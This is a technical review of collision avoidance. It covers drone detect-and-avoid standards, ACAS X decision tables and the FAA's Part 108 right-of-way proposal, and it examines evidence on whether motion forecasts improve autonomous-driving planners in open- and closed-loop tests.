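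For small drones, the standards organisation ASTM has a separate specification, F3442, titled *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*. It covers only avoiding crewed aircraft, not birds or other drones. It sets performance thresholds and leaves the design to the manufacturer. PX4's *Detect and Avoid*, part of the documentation for an open-source autopilot, gives the specification's well-clear distances as 2,000 ft (610 m) horizontally and 250 ft (76 m) vertically.

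If a small drone meets the same helicopter and descends at 5 m/s, it needs 15 s to get 76 m below it. The drone must finish descending before the helicopter is within 610 m, so it has to start when they are 1.8 km apart. If it only needs to avoid a near mid-air collision, it can wait until they are about 640 m apart, 8 s before contact.

### How ACAS X decides when to act

Well-clear limits don't determine when a drone should manoeuvre. Acting early may disrupt its flight unnecessarily if the other aircraft was about to turn away, but waiting may leave too little time to manoeuvre. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, handles this trade-off with tables computed in advance.

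ACAS Xa, the version for airliners and other large crewed aircraft, succeeds TCAS, whose hand-written rules rely heavily on tau. ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. The FAA has funded the development of several versions, but its officials said that adapting the technology to drones flying out of their operators' sight was still in its early stages, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

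ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. In such a model, what happens next depends on the current state, the action taken and chance, but not on anything earlier. The state includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft. Designers assign a very high cost to a collision and a small one to a manoeuvre, then calculate the expected cost of every state:

cost(*s*) = lowest value, over all actions *a*, of [immediate cost of *a* + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · cost(*s*′)]

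Here *P* is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to the next state *s*′. The calculation begins at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards.

#### A small example

Suppose a helicopter is approaching a drone, and the drone can start an avoidance manoeuvre 30, 20 or 10 s before a possible collision. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for a manoeuvre. In every 10 s, the helicopter has a 60% chance of turning away for good. A manoeuvre fails in 1% of cases if it starts at 30 s, 2% at 20 s and 20% at 10 s.

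| Time left | Expected cost of manoeuvring | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 + 20% · 1,000 = 210 | 40% · 1,000 = 400 | Manoeuvre |
| 20 s | 10 + 2% · 1,000 = 30 | 40% · 210 = 84 | Manoeuvre |
| 30 s | 10 + 1% · 1,000 = 20 | 40% · 30 = 12 | Wait |

The cost of waiting at 30 s assumes that the drone will make the best choice available at 20 s, so the table evaluates a policy instead of a fixed path. If the drone could never manoeuvre later, waiting would carry a collision risk of 0.4³, or 6.4%, and a cost of 64, so manoeuvring at once would be better. Because the drone can still act at 20 s, the risk of waiting is only 0.8%, slightly lower than that of manoeuvring immediately, and the drone leaves its route in 40% of encounters.

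A delay can reverse the decision. If a remote pilot needs 10 s to respond, an instruction given with 30 s left takes effect with 20 s left. The expected cost of giving the instruction is then 18, compared with 36 for waiting, so the system should alert the pilot immediately.

The result also depends on how the other aircraft is assumed to behave. If only 20% of helicopters turn away in each interval, with no response delay, waiting at 30 s costs 24 and manoeuvring costs 20. A table based on one kind of traffic could therefore lead to poor decisions in another.

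The real tables cover far more states, but the difficult calculation is done before take-off. In flight, the computer looks up the costs for the current state. If the sensor readings leave that state uncertain, it can average the costs over several possible states, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

### Tests and weaknesses

ACAS Xu can trap a drone in a loop. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which an aircraft repeatedly turned away from another aircraft, then back towards its route, without reaching its destination. They attribute this to a lack of information about where each aircraft is meant to go.

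Their alternative controller plans 120 s ahead, using every aircraft's next waypoint, and recalculates the plan every second. It calculates a series of commands, so if there is a 4 s delay, the aircraft can use the command intended for the present moment. An ordinary controller would apply a command calculated for the situation 4 s earlier.

In simulated encounters between two aircraft, this method scored better than ACAS Xu on losses of well clear, near mid-air collisions and extra distance flown. But it received route information that ACAS Xu did not have, and its target separation was 1.8 nautical miles (3.3 km), far more than the 4,000 ft used to score the test. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for sharing flight plans than for replacing the tables.

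Two aircraft can also come into conflict when each tries to avoid the other independently. NASA's DAIDALUS, a reference program for DO-365, calculates which headings, speeds and climb rates would keep a drone well clear, assuming that the other aircraft does not manoeuvre. NASA has formally verified the program's core algorithms, but this cannot ensure that the other aircraft won't manoeuvre. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) points out that DAIDALUS does not explicitly coordinate aircraft, so two of them may choose the same direction and fail to avoid each other, for example by both climbing. On airliners, TCAS prevents this by coordinating opposite vertical manoeuvres over a data link.

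#### When detection comes too late

All these systems need to detect the other aircraft in time. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their GPS position at least once a second through a system called ADS-B. One drone operator told GAO that its drones could pick up these signals from a few miles away. But gliders, balloons, crop-spraying aircraft and some helicopters do not have to carry ADS-B, and some military and police flights may switch it off.

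In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (November 2026), Callari, Kamon and colleagues at Amazon's delivery-drone division assume that a drone can reliably track aircraft that lack ADS-B only within 1 km. In the head-on example, the drone and the other aircraft close that distance in 12.5 s. At 1 km, the descending drone can no longer stay well clear, but it can still avoid a near mid-air collision if it recognises the danger within about 4 s.

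Callari and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an escape direction. The simpler one steers away from the point where the other aircraft should be closest. The second accounts for cameras measuring an object's direction much better than its distance.

For example, a helicopter may be flying level across a drone's route and be forecast to pass 40 m to the drone's right and 10 m above it at the closest point. The simple method sends the drone mostly left. But if the distance estimate is wrong, the helicopter may pass on the left, and the drone will have moved towards it. The height forecast is more reliable here, so the second method sends the drone down.

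They measured each method by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = unsafe encounters with the manoeuvre / unsafe encounters without it

A ratio of 0.2 would mean the system prevented 80% of them. The second method did substantially better across a large set of simulated encounters. Both methods assume the other aircraft flies straight, although Callari and colleagues note that patrol helicopters and paramotors turn more often than aircraft cruising at high altitude. They also have the drone commit to one manoeuvre, because they expect little benefit from changing it in the few seconds left.

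### Who should give way?

Under current US rules, small drones must yield to all other aircraft and stay within their operator's sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. GAO counted more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight by December 2025, and most of them relied on receiving ADS-B signals.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing these individual approvals with a general rule, Part 108. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), it would cover drones of up to 1,320 lb (599 kg), generally flying below 400 ft and at no more than 87 knots (45 m/s). The drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A drone would still have to yield:

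- to aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B or another approved device;
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
- to aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over the most densely populated areas.

More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on that topic and on position broadcasting for 14 days. The FAA sent a final rule to the White House for review on 10 July, but Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not public. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final version may therefore differ from the proposal.

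#### The case for the proposal

Supporters of wider broadcasting argue that it is the most practical way to prevent collisions. A drone can receive ADS-B signals from far enough away to change its route gently. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, and microphones pick up wind and traffic as well as aircraft. Some commenters told the FAA that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast was too expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. One drone company told GAO that extra sensors add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous if it hits an aircraft.

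The proposal would give pilots a reason to broadcast without requiring it. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed aircraft below 500 ft but rejected this because of the cost.

#### The case against it

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) wants every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to have some form of detect-and-avoid capability, and wants the right of way to keep depending on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions would "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

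Pilots, like drones, can yield only to aircraft they can detect. A drone 2 m across looks as small from 560 m as the helicopter did from 2.8 km. At a closing speed of 80 m/s, the drone and the pilot's aircraft would close that distance in 7 s. The drone's required anti-collision lights would help the pilot see it, but the pilot would generally get no electronic warning, because the FAA restricts ADS-B transmissions from drones to avoid overloading the frequency.

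This objection seems strong, and the FAA has raised a similar one. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without position-broadcasting equipment yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that these aircraft might have difficulty yielding.

On 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4, a drone about 35 cm across, hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 300 ft near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely with a dented rotor blade. The drone's operator had deliberately flown it out of sight, and the NTSB blamed the collision on his resulting failure to see and avoid the helicopter. Under the proposed rule, the helicopter's crew would instead have to yield to a Part 108 drone in the open if the helicopter was not broadcasting a signal and none of the other exceptions applied. By the same measure of apparent size, a crew flying at 60 m/s would have less than 2 s to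 react to a drone as small as the Phantom.

In a survey of crop-spraying operators described in AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*, 20% reported at least one unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025, up from 16% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. The figures come from the agricultural association, which opposes the proposal, and they do not include how close the aircraft came. But they suggest that unsafe encounters are becoming more common in the airspace where Part 108 drones would fly.

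#### Portable transmitters

A cheap portable transmitter could address many of both sides' concerns, because it would let drones detect gliders, balloons and other aircraft that have no electrical system. The FAA has tested prototypes, but the aircraft's structure and the transmitter's position in the cockpit can weaken the signal. Some pilots also object to being tracked. The FAA already has a standard for a simpler beacon, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development cost. When the FAA reopened comments in January 2026, it was still asking whether any suitable devices were available.

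## Tests of planning on the forecast against planning on the present scene

The most direct way to measure a forecast's value is to run the same planner with and without the forecast. Zeng and colleagues did this with their planner RiskWorld, which chooses among twelve trajectories reaching 3 s ahead.

### A forecast against a frozen scene

RiskWorld makes its choice in five steps:

1. It scores the twelve trajectories on current information and provisionally picks the best.
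2. It forecasts which areas will be occupied at six moments, half a second apart.
3. For each trajectory, it checks the places where the vehicle would be at those moments, once in the forecast and once in a copy of the present scene held still.
4. If the forecast shows more occupancy than the frozen copy, it can raise the trajectory's collision score. It never lowers a score.
5. It keeps its provisional choice unless the added risk is large enough and another trajectory looks safer without straying much further from what a human driver would do.

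The planner can therefore avoid a space that is about to fill, but it gains nothing from one that is about to clear.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The figures are the share of checks in which the planned position overlapped another road user:

| Version | Up to 1 s | Up to 2 s | Up to 3 s | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present scene only | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
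| With the forecast | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| With the forecast, but predicted movement set to zero | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.12% |

The average overlap rate fell by a quarter, but a handful of incidents could account for the whole gain. The test used 5,119 samples with six checks each, or 30,714 checks. At 3 s, the rate was 0.17% (about 52 overlaps) without the forecast and 0.14% (about 43) with it, a difference of roughly nine. Because the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 12. The overlaps are also not independent, because one trajectory can overlap the same car at several moments, and the samples are only half a second apart, so the same incident can recur in the next sample.

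The last row suggests that the improvement came from the predicted movement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network was trained with movement and might do badly without it for other reasons.

The system also received the true present and past positions of other road users, taken from human annotations. A car that has to find them with its own sensors would have a worse forecast. Even without the learned forecast, the system's risk maps include how close road users will come if they hold their speed and direction, so the test measures what a learned forecast adds to a simple one.

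Planning on the forecast took little extra computing. The forecast itself took about 14 ms, and going from one trajectory to 24 added only about 1 ms because all the trajectories share the same forecast.

### Forecasting the risk from each object

A month earlier, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had published an unrelated system, also called RiskWorld. From 16 video frames of the road, it estimates which object will become dangerous in the next 3 s, but it doesn't plan. They tested it on RiskBench, a set of 6,916 simulated driving scenes.

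One test compared forecasts of each object's risk with simply repeating the present value, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. For predictions 3 s ahead, the forecasts' score was 59.8% lower. A forecast can achieve a reduction this large without being very accurate. If an object does become dangerous and its present risk is 20%, repeating that value gives an error of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, while a forecast of 50% gives 0.25, which is 61% lower. The test also covered only objects that the annotations marked as the source of danger, so a method that always predicted rising risk would have done well.

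Their comparison with other methods is more informative. F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of dangerous objects found:

| Method | F1 | False alarms in harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about anything within 10 m | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| Kalman filter, which extends each object's recent motion | 46.7% | 18.8% |
| QCNet, a learned forecaster | 46.4% | 14.5% |
| Li and colleagues' RiskWorld | 63.0% | 2.1% |
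| The same system without step-by-step forecasting | 60.2% | 5.9% |

The learned forecaster did no better than the Kalman filter on F1, and both did worse than a rule that uses only present distance. Li and colleagues' system beat all three, but forecasting explains only part of its lead. Removing the step-by-step forecast lowered the score by 2.8 points, although it improved the result in scenes that ended in a collision. Removing the pretrained video features lowered the score by 12.4 points. Recognising what was in the scene seems to have mattered more than predicting how it would develop.

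### Forecasting collisions while driving

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested a collision forecast on recordings and then let a planner drive with it. The planner works in CARLA and receives an exact overhead view of its surroundings. Ten times a second, it tries 270 series of steering and pedal commands and predicts the next 1.6 s for each, in 16 steps. The score of a series is

score = predicted reward − 50 · (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₆)/16

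where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that a collision has happened by step *k*.

The test on recorded data used 450 collisions and 150 harmless stretches of driving from the model's training data. The model received the preceding 1.6 s of data and the commands the driver then gave. From one second before impact, it put the probability of a collision within its forecast horizon above 50% for 95% to 97% of the collisions. The probability stayed below 50% throughout every harmless stretch.

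However, the model tended to predict that collisions would happen later than they did. At 1.6 s before impact, it gave a probability above 50% that the collision would happen by its actual time for only 56% of collisions. At 0.1 s before impact, the share was still only 68%.

Predicting a collision too late makes a dangerous plan look safer than it is. If a collision is certain at step 8, nine of the sixteen probabilities are 1 and the penalty is about 28. If the model predicts it at step 12 instead, only five are 1 and the penalty is about 16. The planner might then accept the plan for a moderate gain in progress.

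#### When the forecast chooses the plan

The finished system's collision forecasts became far less useful as warnings once it was driving. It had 68 collisions while moving in 228 simulated drives. In the last 1.6 s before impact, the predicted collision probability passed 50% in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

This is partly a selection effect. The planner avoids plans that the model rates as dangerous, so the collisions that remain are mostly ones the model failed to predict. Qu and colleagues prove a related result: even if a model's errors average zero for every plan, the highest-scoring plan will be overrated on average. Recorded driving cannot reveal this selection effect, because the forecast doesn't influence what the driver does.

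They also added the planner's parts one at a time. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations:

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates an expert, no planning | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Plans on predicted reward only | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Adds the collision penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
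| Adds learning from its own driving and more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 |

Planning on the forecast did not clearly help until the planner penalized collisions. The penalty raised the score by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13). This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but every planning version used the same kind of forecast, so the result does not show whether planning on a forecast is better than planning on the present scene.

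Qu and colleagues also trained another method, DreamerV3, on the same data. It learns from driving simulated by a forecasting model, then chooses each action directly, without comparing possible futures as it drives. It scored 0.82, not significantly different from the finished system's 0.80, and hit pedestrians less often, at 1.1 per 100 km. Using forecasts during training may therefore be as useful as using them while driving.

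#### Most moments do not change

Qu and colleagues also checked an early version of their model against a copy of the present. They asked what the traffic light, nearby pedestrians and the road ahead would be like in 1.6 s, and counted correct answers:

| Question | Random moments: forecast | Random moments: copy | Moments with a change: forecast | Moments with a change: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
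| State of the traffic light | 93.5% | 90.8% | 76.7% | 2.7% |
| Pedestrian near the path | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Vehicle ahead | 94.8% | 95.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% |

At random moments, the copy of the present scene was about as good as the forecast, because little changes in 1.6 s. A benchmark made of ordinary driving will therefore show little benefit from forecasting, however good the forecast is. When something did change, the forecast was much better than the copy for traffic lights, somewhat better for vehicles and hardly better for pedestrians. When a pedestrian does something different, the copy can be right only if the model misread the present. This apparently happened about half the time, so better perception might help more than better forecasting.

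### Why recordings cannot settle the question

Zeng and colleagues ran an open-loop test, which scores planned trajectories against a recording without driving them. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the vehicle, so its choices affect what happens next.

Recorded road users don't react to the planner. If the planner merges ahead of another car, the recorded car keeps going and the test counts a collision, although a real driver might have slowed down. Hesitating at a junction has no effect on later samples, because the next one starts from where the human driver was by then.

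Open-loop tests also do not let errors build up. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open-loop test puts the vehicle back on the recorded path at every step. If a planner drifts 10 cm towards the kerb every half second, the test registers an error of 10 cm each time, but a car that drove this way for 10 s would be 2 m off course.

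*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) shows that testing planners without replanning can hide substantial differences between them. It compares networks trained in the usual way on recordings with networks trained on the consequences of their own output. The two kinds performed about equally well when they produced 6 s of motion in one go. When they replanned as often as possible, each time from where they had ended up, the second kind had 17% to 35% fewer collisions on three datasets.

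Planners that score better in open-loop tests can drive worse in closed-loop ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that learned planners predicted human driving well but struggled to drive safely in simulation, while rule-based planners showed the opposite pattern. A rule-based method more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in the closed-loop test. In the public challenge described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the best closed-loop entry was still mostly rule-based.

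Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because their traffic is simulated. In the benchmark used for both of those results, introduced by *NuPlan* (2021), other vehicles either replay their recorded movements, and so may drive into the test vehicle, or react to it according to a model.

### Simple forecasts in closed-loop tests

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested three learned planners with perfect forecasts (the true future movements of other road users), with the usual forecasts, and with none. Perfect forecasts did not improve driving. In one scene, a planner called DTPP avoided a crossing pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast but hit the pedestrian when given the perfect one.

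The future may still matter, because the planners had learned to work with imperfect forecasts and may not have been able to use better ones. The "no forecast" condition also filled the input with zeros instead of showing the planner a frozen scene. The paper attributes the result to the planners' candidate trajectories, which were often unrealistic. In a scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners shown in the paper proposed even one.

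The paper's own planner, SPDM, proposes a wider range of manoeuvres, including lane changes, and uses a constant-velocity forecast to check them for collisions. It outperformed the existing planners by a large margin in difficult scenes.

#### Constant velocity against a learned forecast

In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SPDM against BIBeR, a planner that takes SPDM's proposals and ranks them with a learned forecast. BIBeR repeatedly adjusts everyone's likely movements to each other, so it can expect another driver to make room. The scores run from 0 to 100:

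| Scenes | Simulated traffic | SPDM, constant velocity | BIBeR, learned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly routine (1,118) | Formula for following the car ahead | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Lane changes (30) | Formula for following the car ahead | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Mostly routine (1,118) | Learned from human driving | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Lane changes (30) | Learned from human driving | 63.4 | 70.0 |

In routine scenes, assuming constant velocity worked as well as using the learned forecast, or slightly better. The learned forecast had a clear lead only when cars had to change lanes among more human-like drivers. That 6.6-point lead comes from 30 scenes, so two scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score would be enough to produce it. BIBeR also allows for mutual reactions, which may explain the lead as much as the forecast does.

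The formula-driven traffic helps the simpler planner, because its cars move much as a constant-velocity forecast predicts. In that traffic, BIBeR needed a constant-velocity check to discard unsafe proposals first. Without the check, its score fell to 89.8 in the routine scenes and 81.2 in the lane changes, below SPDM in both. A planner tuned on such a benchmark could seem not to need a better forecast and then struggle in real traffic.

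#### Changing only the forecast

Shah and colleagues' own experiment isolates the forecast better. They gave one planner three forecasters in turn: constant velocity and two neural networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. All three drove in nuPlan with traffic that reacted to them. For the networks, the position error is for the best of five sampled paths:

| Forecaster | Position error over 3 s | Driving score, 3 s horizon | Position error over 8 s | Driving score, 8 s horizon |
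|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.57 m | 0.70 | 3.87 m | 0.72 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.33 m | 0.64 | 4.71 m | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.38 m | 0.72 | 5.70 m | 0.79 |

The most accurate forecaster over 3 s led to the worst driving, and the least accurate over 8 s led to the best. Constant velocity came second at both horizons. At 8 s it differs from HAICU by 0.07, and each score has a standard error of 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. Trajectron++'s poor result at 8 s is less likely to be due to chance.

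Shah and colleagues conclude that a planner that uses probabilities needs realistic probabilities more than accurate positions. This is plausible, and HAICU gave the true paths a higher probability than Trajectron++ did. But the calibration error they measured directly at 8 s was 0.13 for both networks and 0.14 for constant velocity, so calibration alone cannot explain the differences in driving.

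Making HAICU's forecasts less cautious by cutting their variance to a quarter raised progress along the route from 0.60 to 0.70 of the human driver's. It also reduced safety, as the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 s.

#### Forecasts inside a driving network

Some networks drive without a separate forecaster. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read other vehicles' future positions from such networks' internal signals, to test whether the networks forecast internally. Before near-collisions, the signals often registered the critical vehicle too late, even in networks with good driving scores. When the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, the networks drove worse, although driving should have been easier.

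The researchers then corrected mistaken forecasts inside the networks, and the plans decoded from the networks' signals became safer. This is some of the best evidence that a better forecast can cause a better plan, and it contrasts with the results for planners that ignored perfect forecasts. However, no vehicle drove the decoded plans.

### The comparison that would settle it

None of these driving experiments compares planning on a forecast with planning on a frozen scene while the planner is in control. Shah and colleagues come closest, but even their simplest version projects everyone's motion forward. The nearest equivalent for drones is *OmniRisk*'s simulation, where removing the forecast made collisions far more common. That test was full of fast objects on collision courses, so it is weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

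A decisive experiment would use one planner with the same sensors and candidate trajectories throughout, and give it four views of the future:

- everyone stays where they are;
- everyone keeps their present speed and direction;
- a learned forecast, with probabilities;
- what the others will really do in response to each candidate.

The last is possible only in simulation, and it would show the most that any forecast could achieve. Researchers would have to tune the planner separately for each version, because settings chosen for one could make another perform worse. They would also need to compare the versions at the same average travel time, because a planner can reduce collisions by driving more slowly. The simulated drivers should react as people do, and the results should include impact speeds and needless braking.

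The choice of scenes largely determines whether such an experiment is feasible. Suppose a forecast prevents a quarter of collisions, as in Zeng and colleagues' average. If 2% of runs without the forecast end in a collision, detecting the improvement with 80% probability takes about 10,800 independent runs of each version. If researchers choose difficult scenes in advance, such as cut-ins and merges, and 20% of runs without the forecast end in a collision, about 900 runs of each version are enough. Researchers could then use a separate set of routine scenes to measure how much delay and how many false alarms the forecast causes when nothing is about to change.
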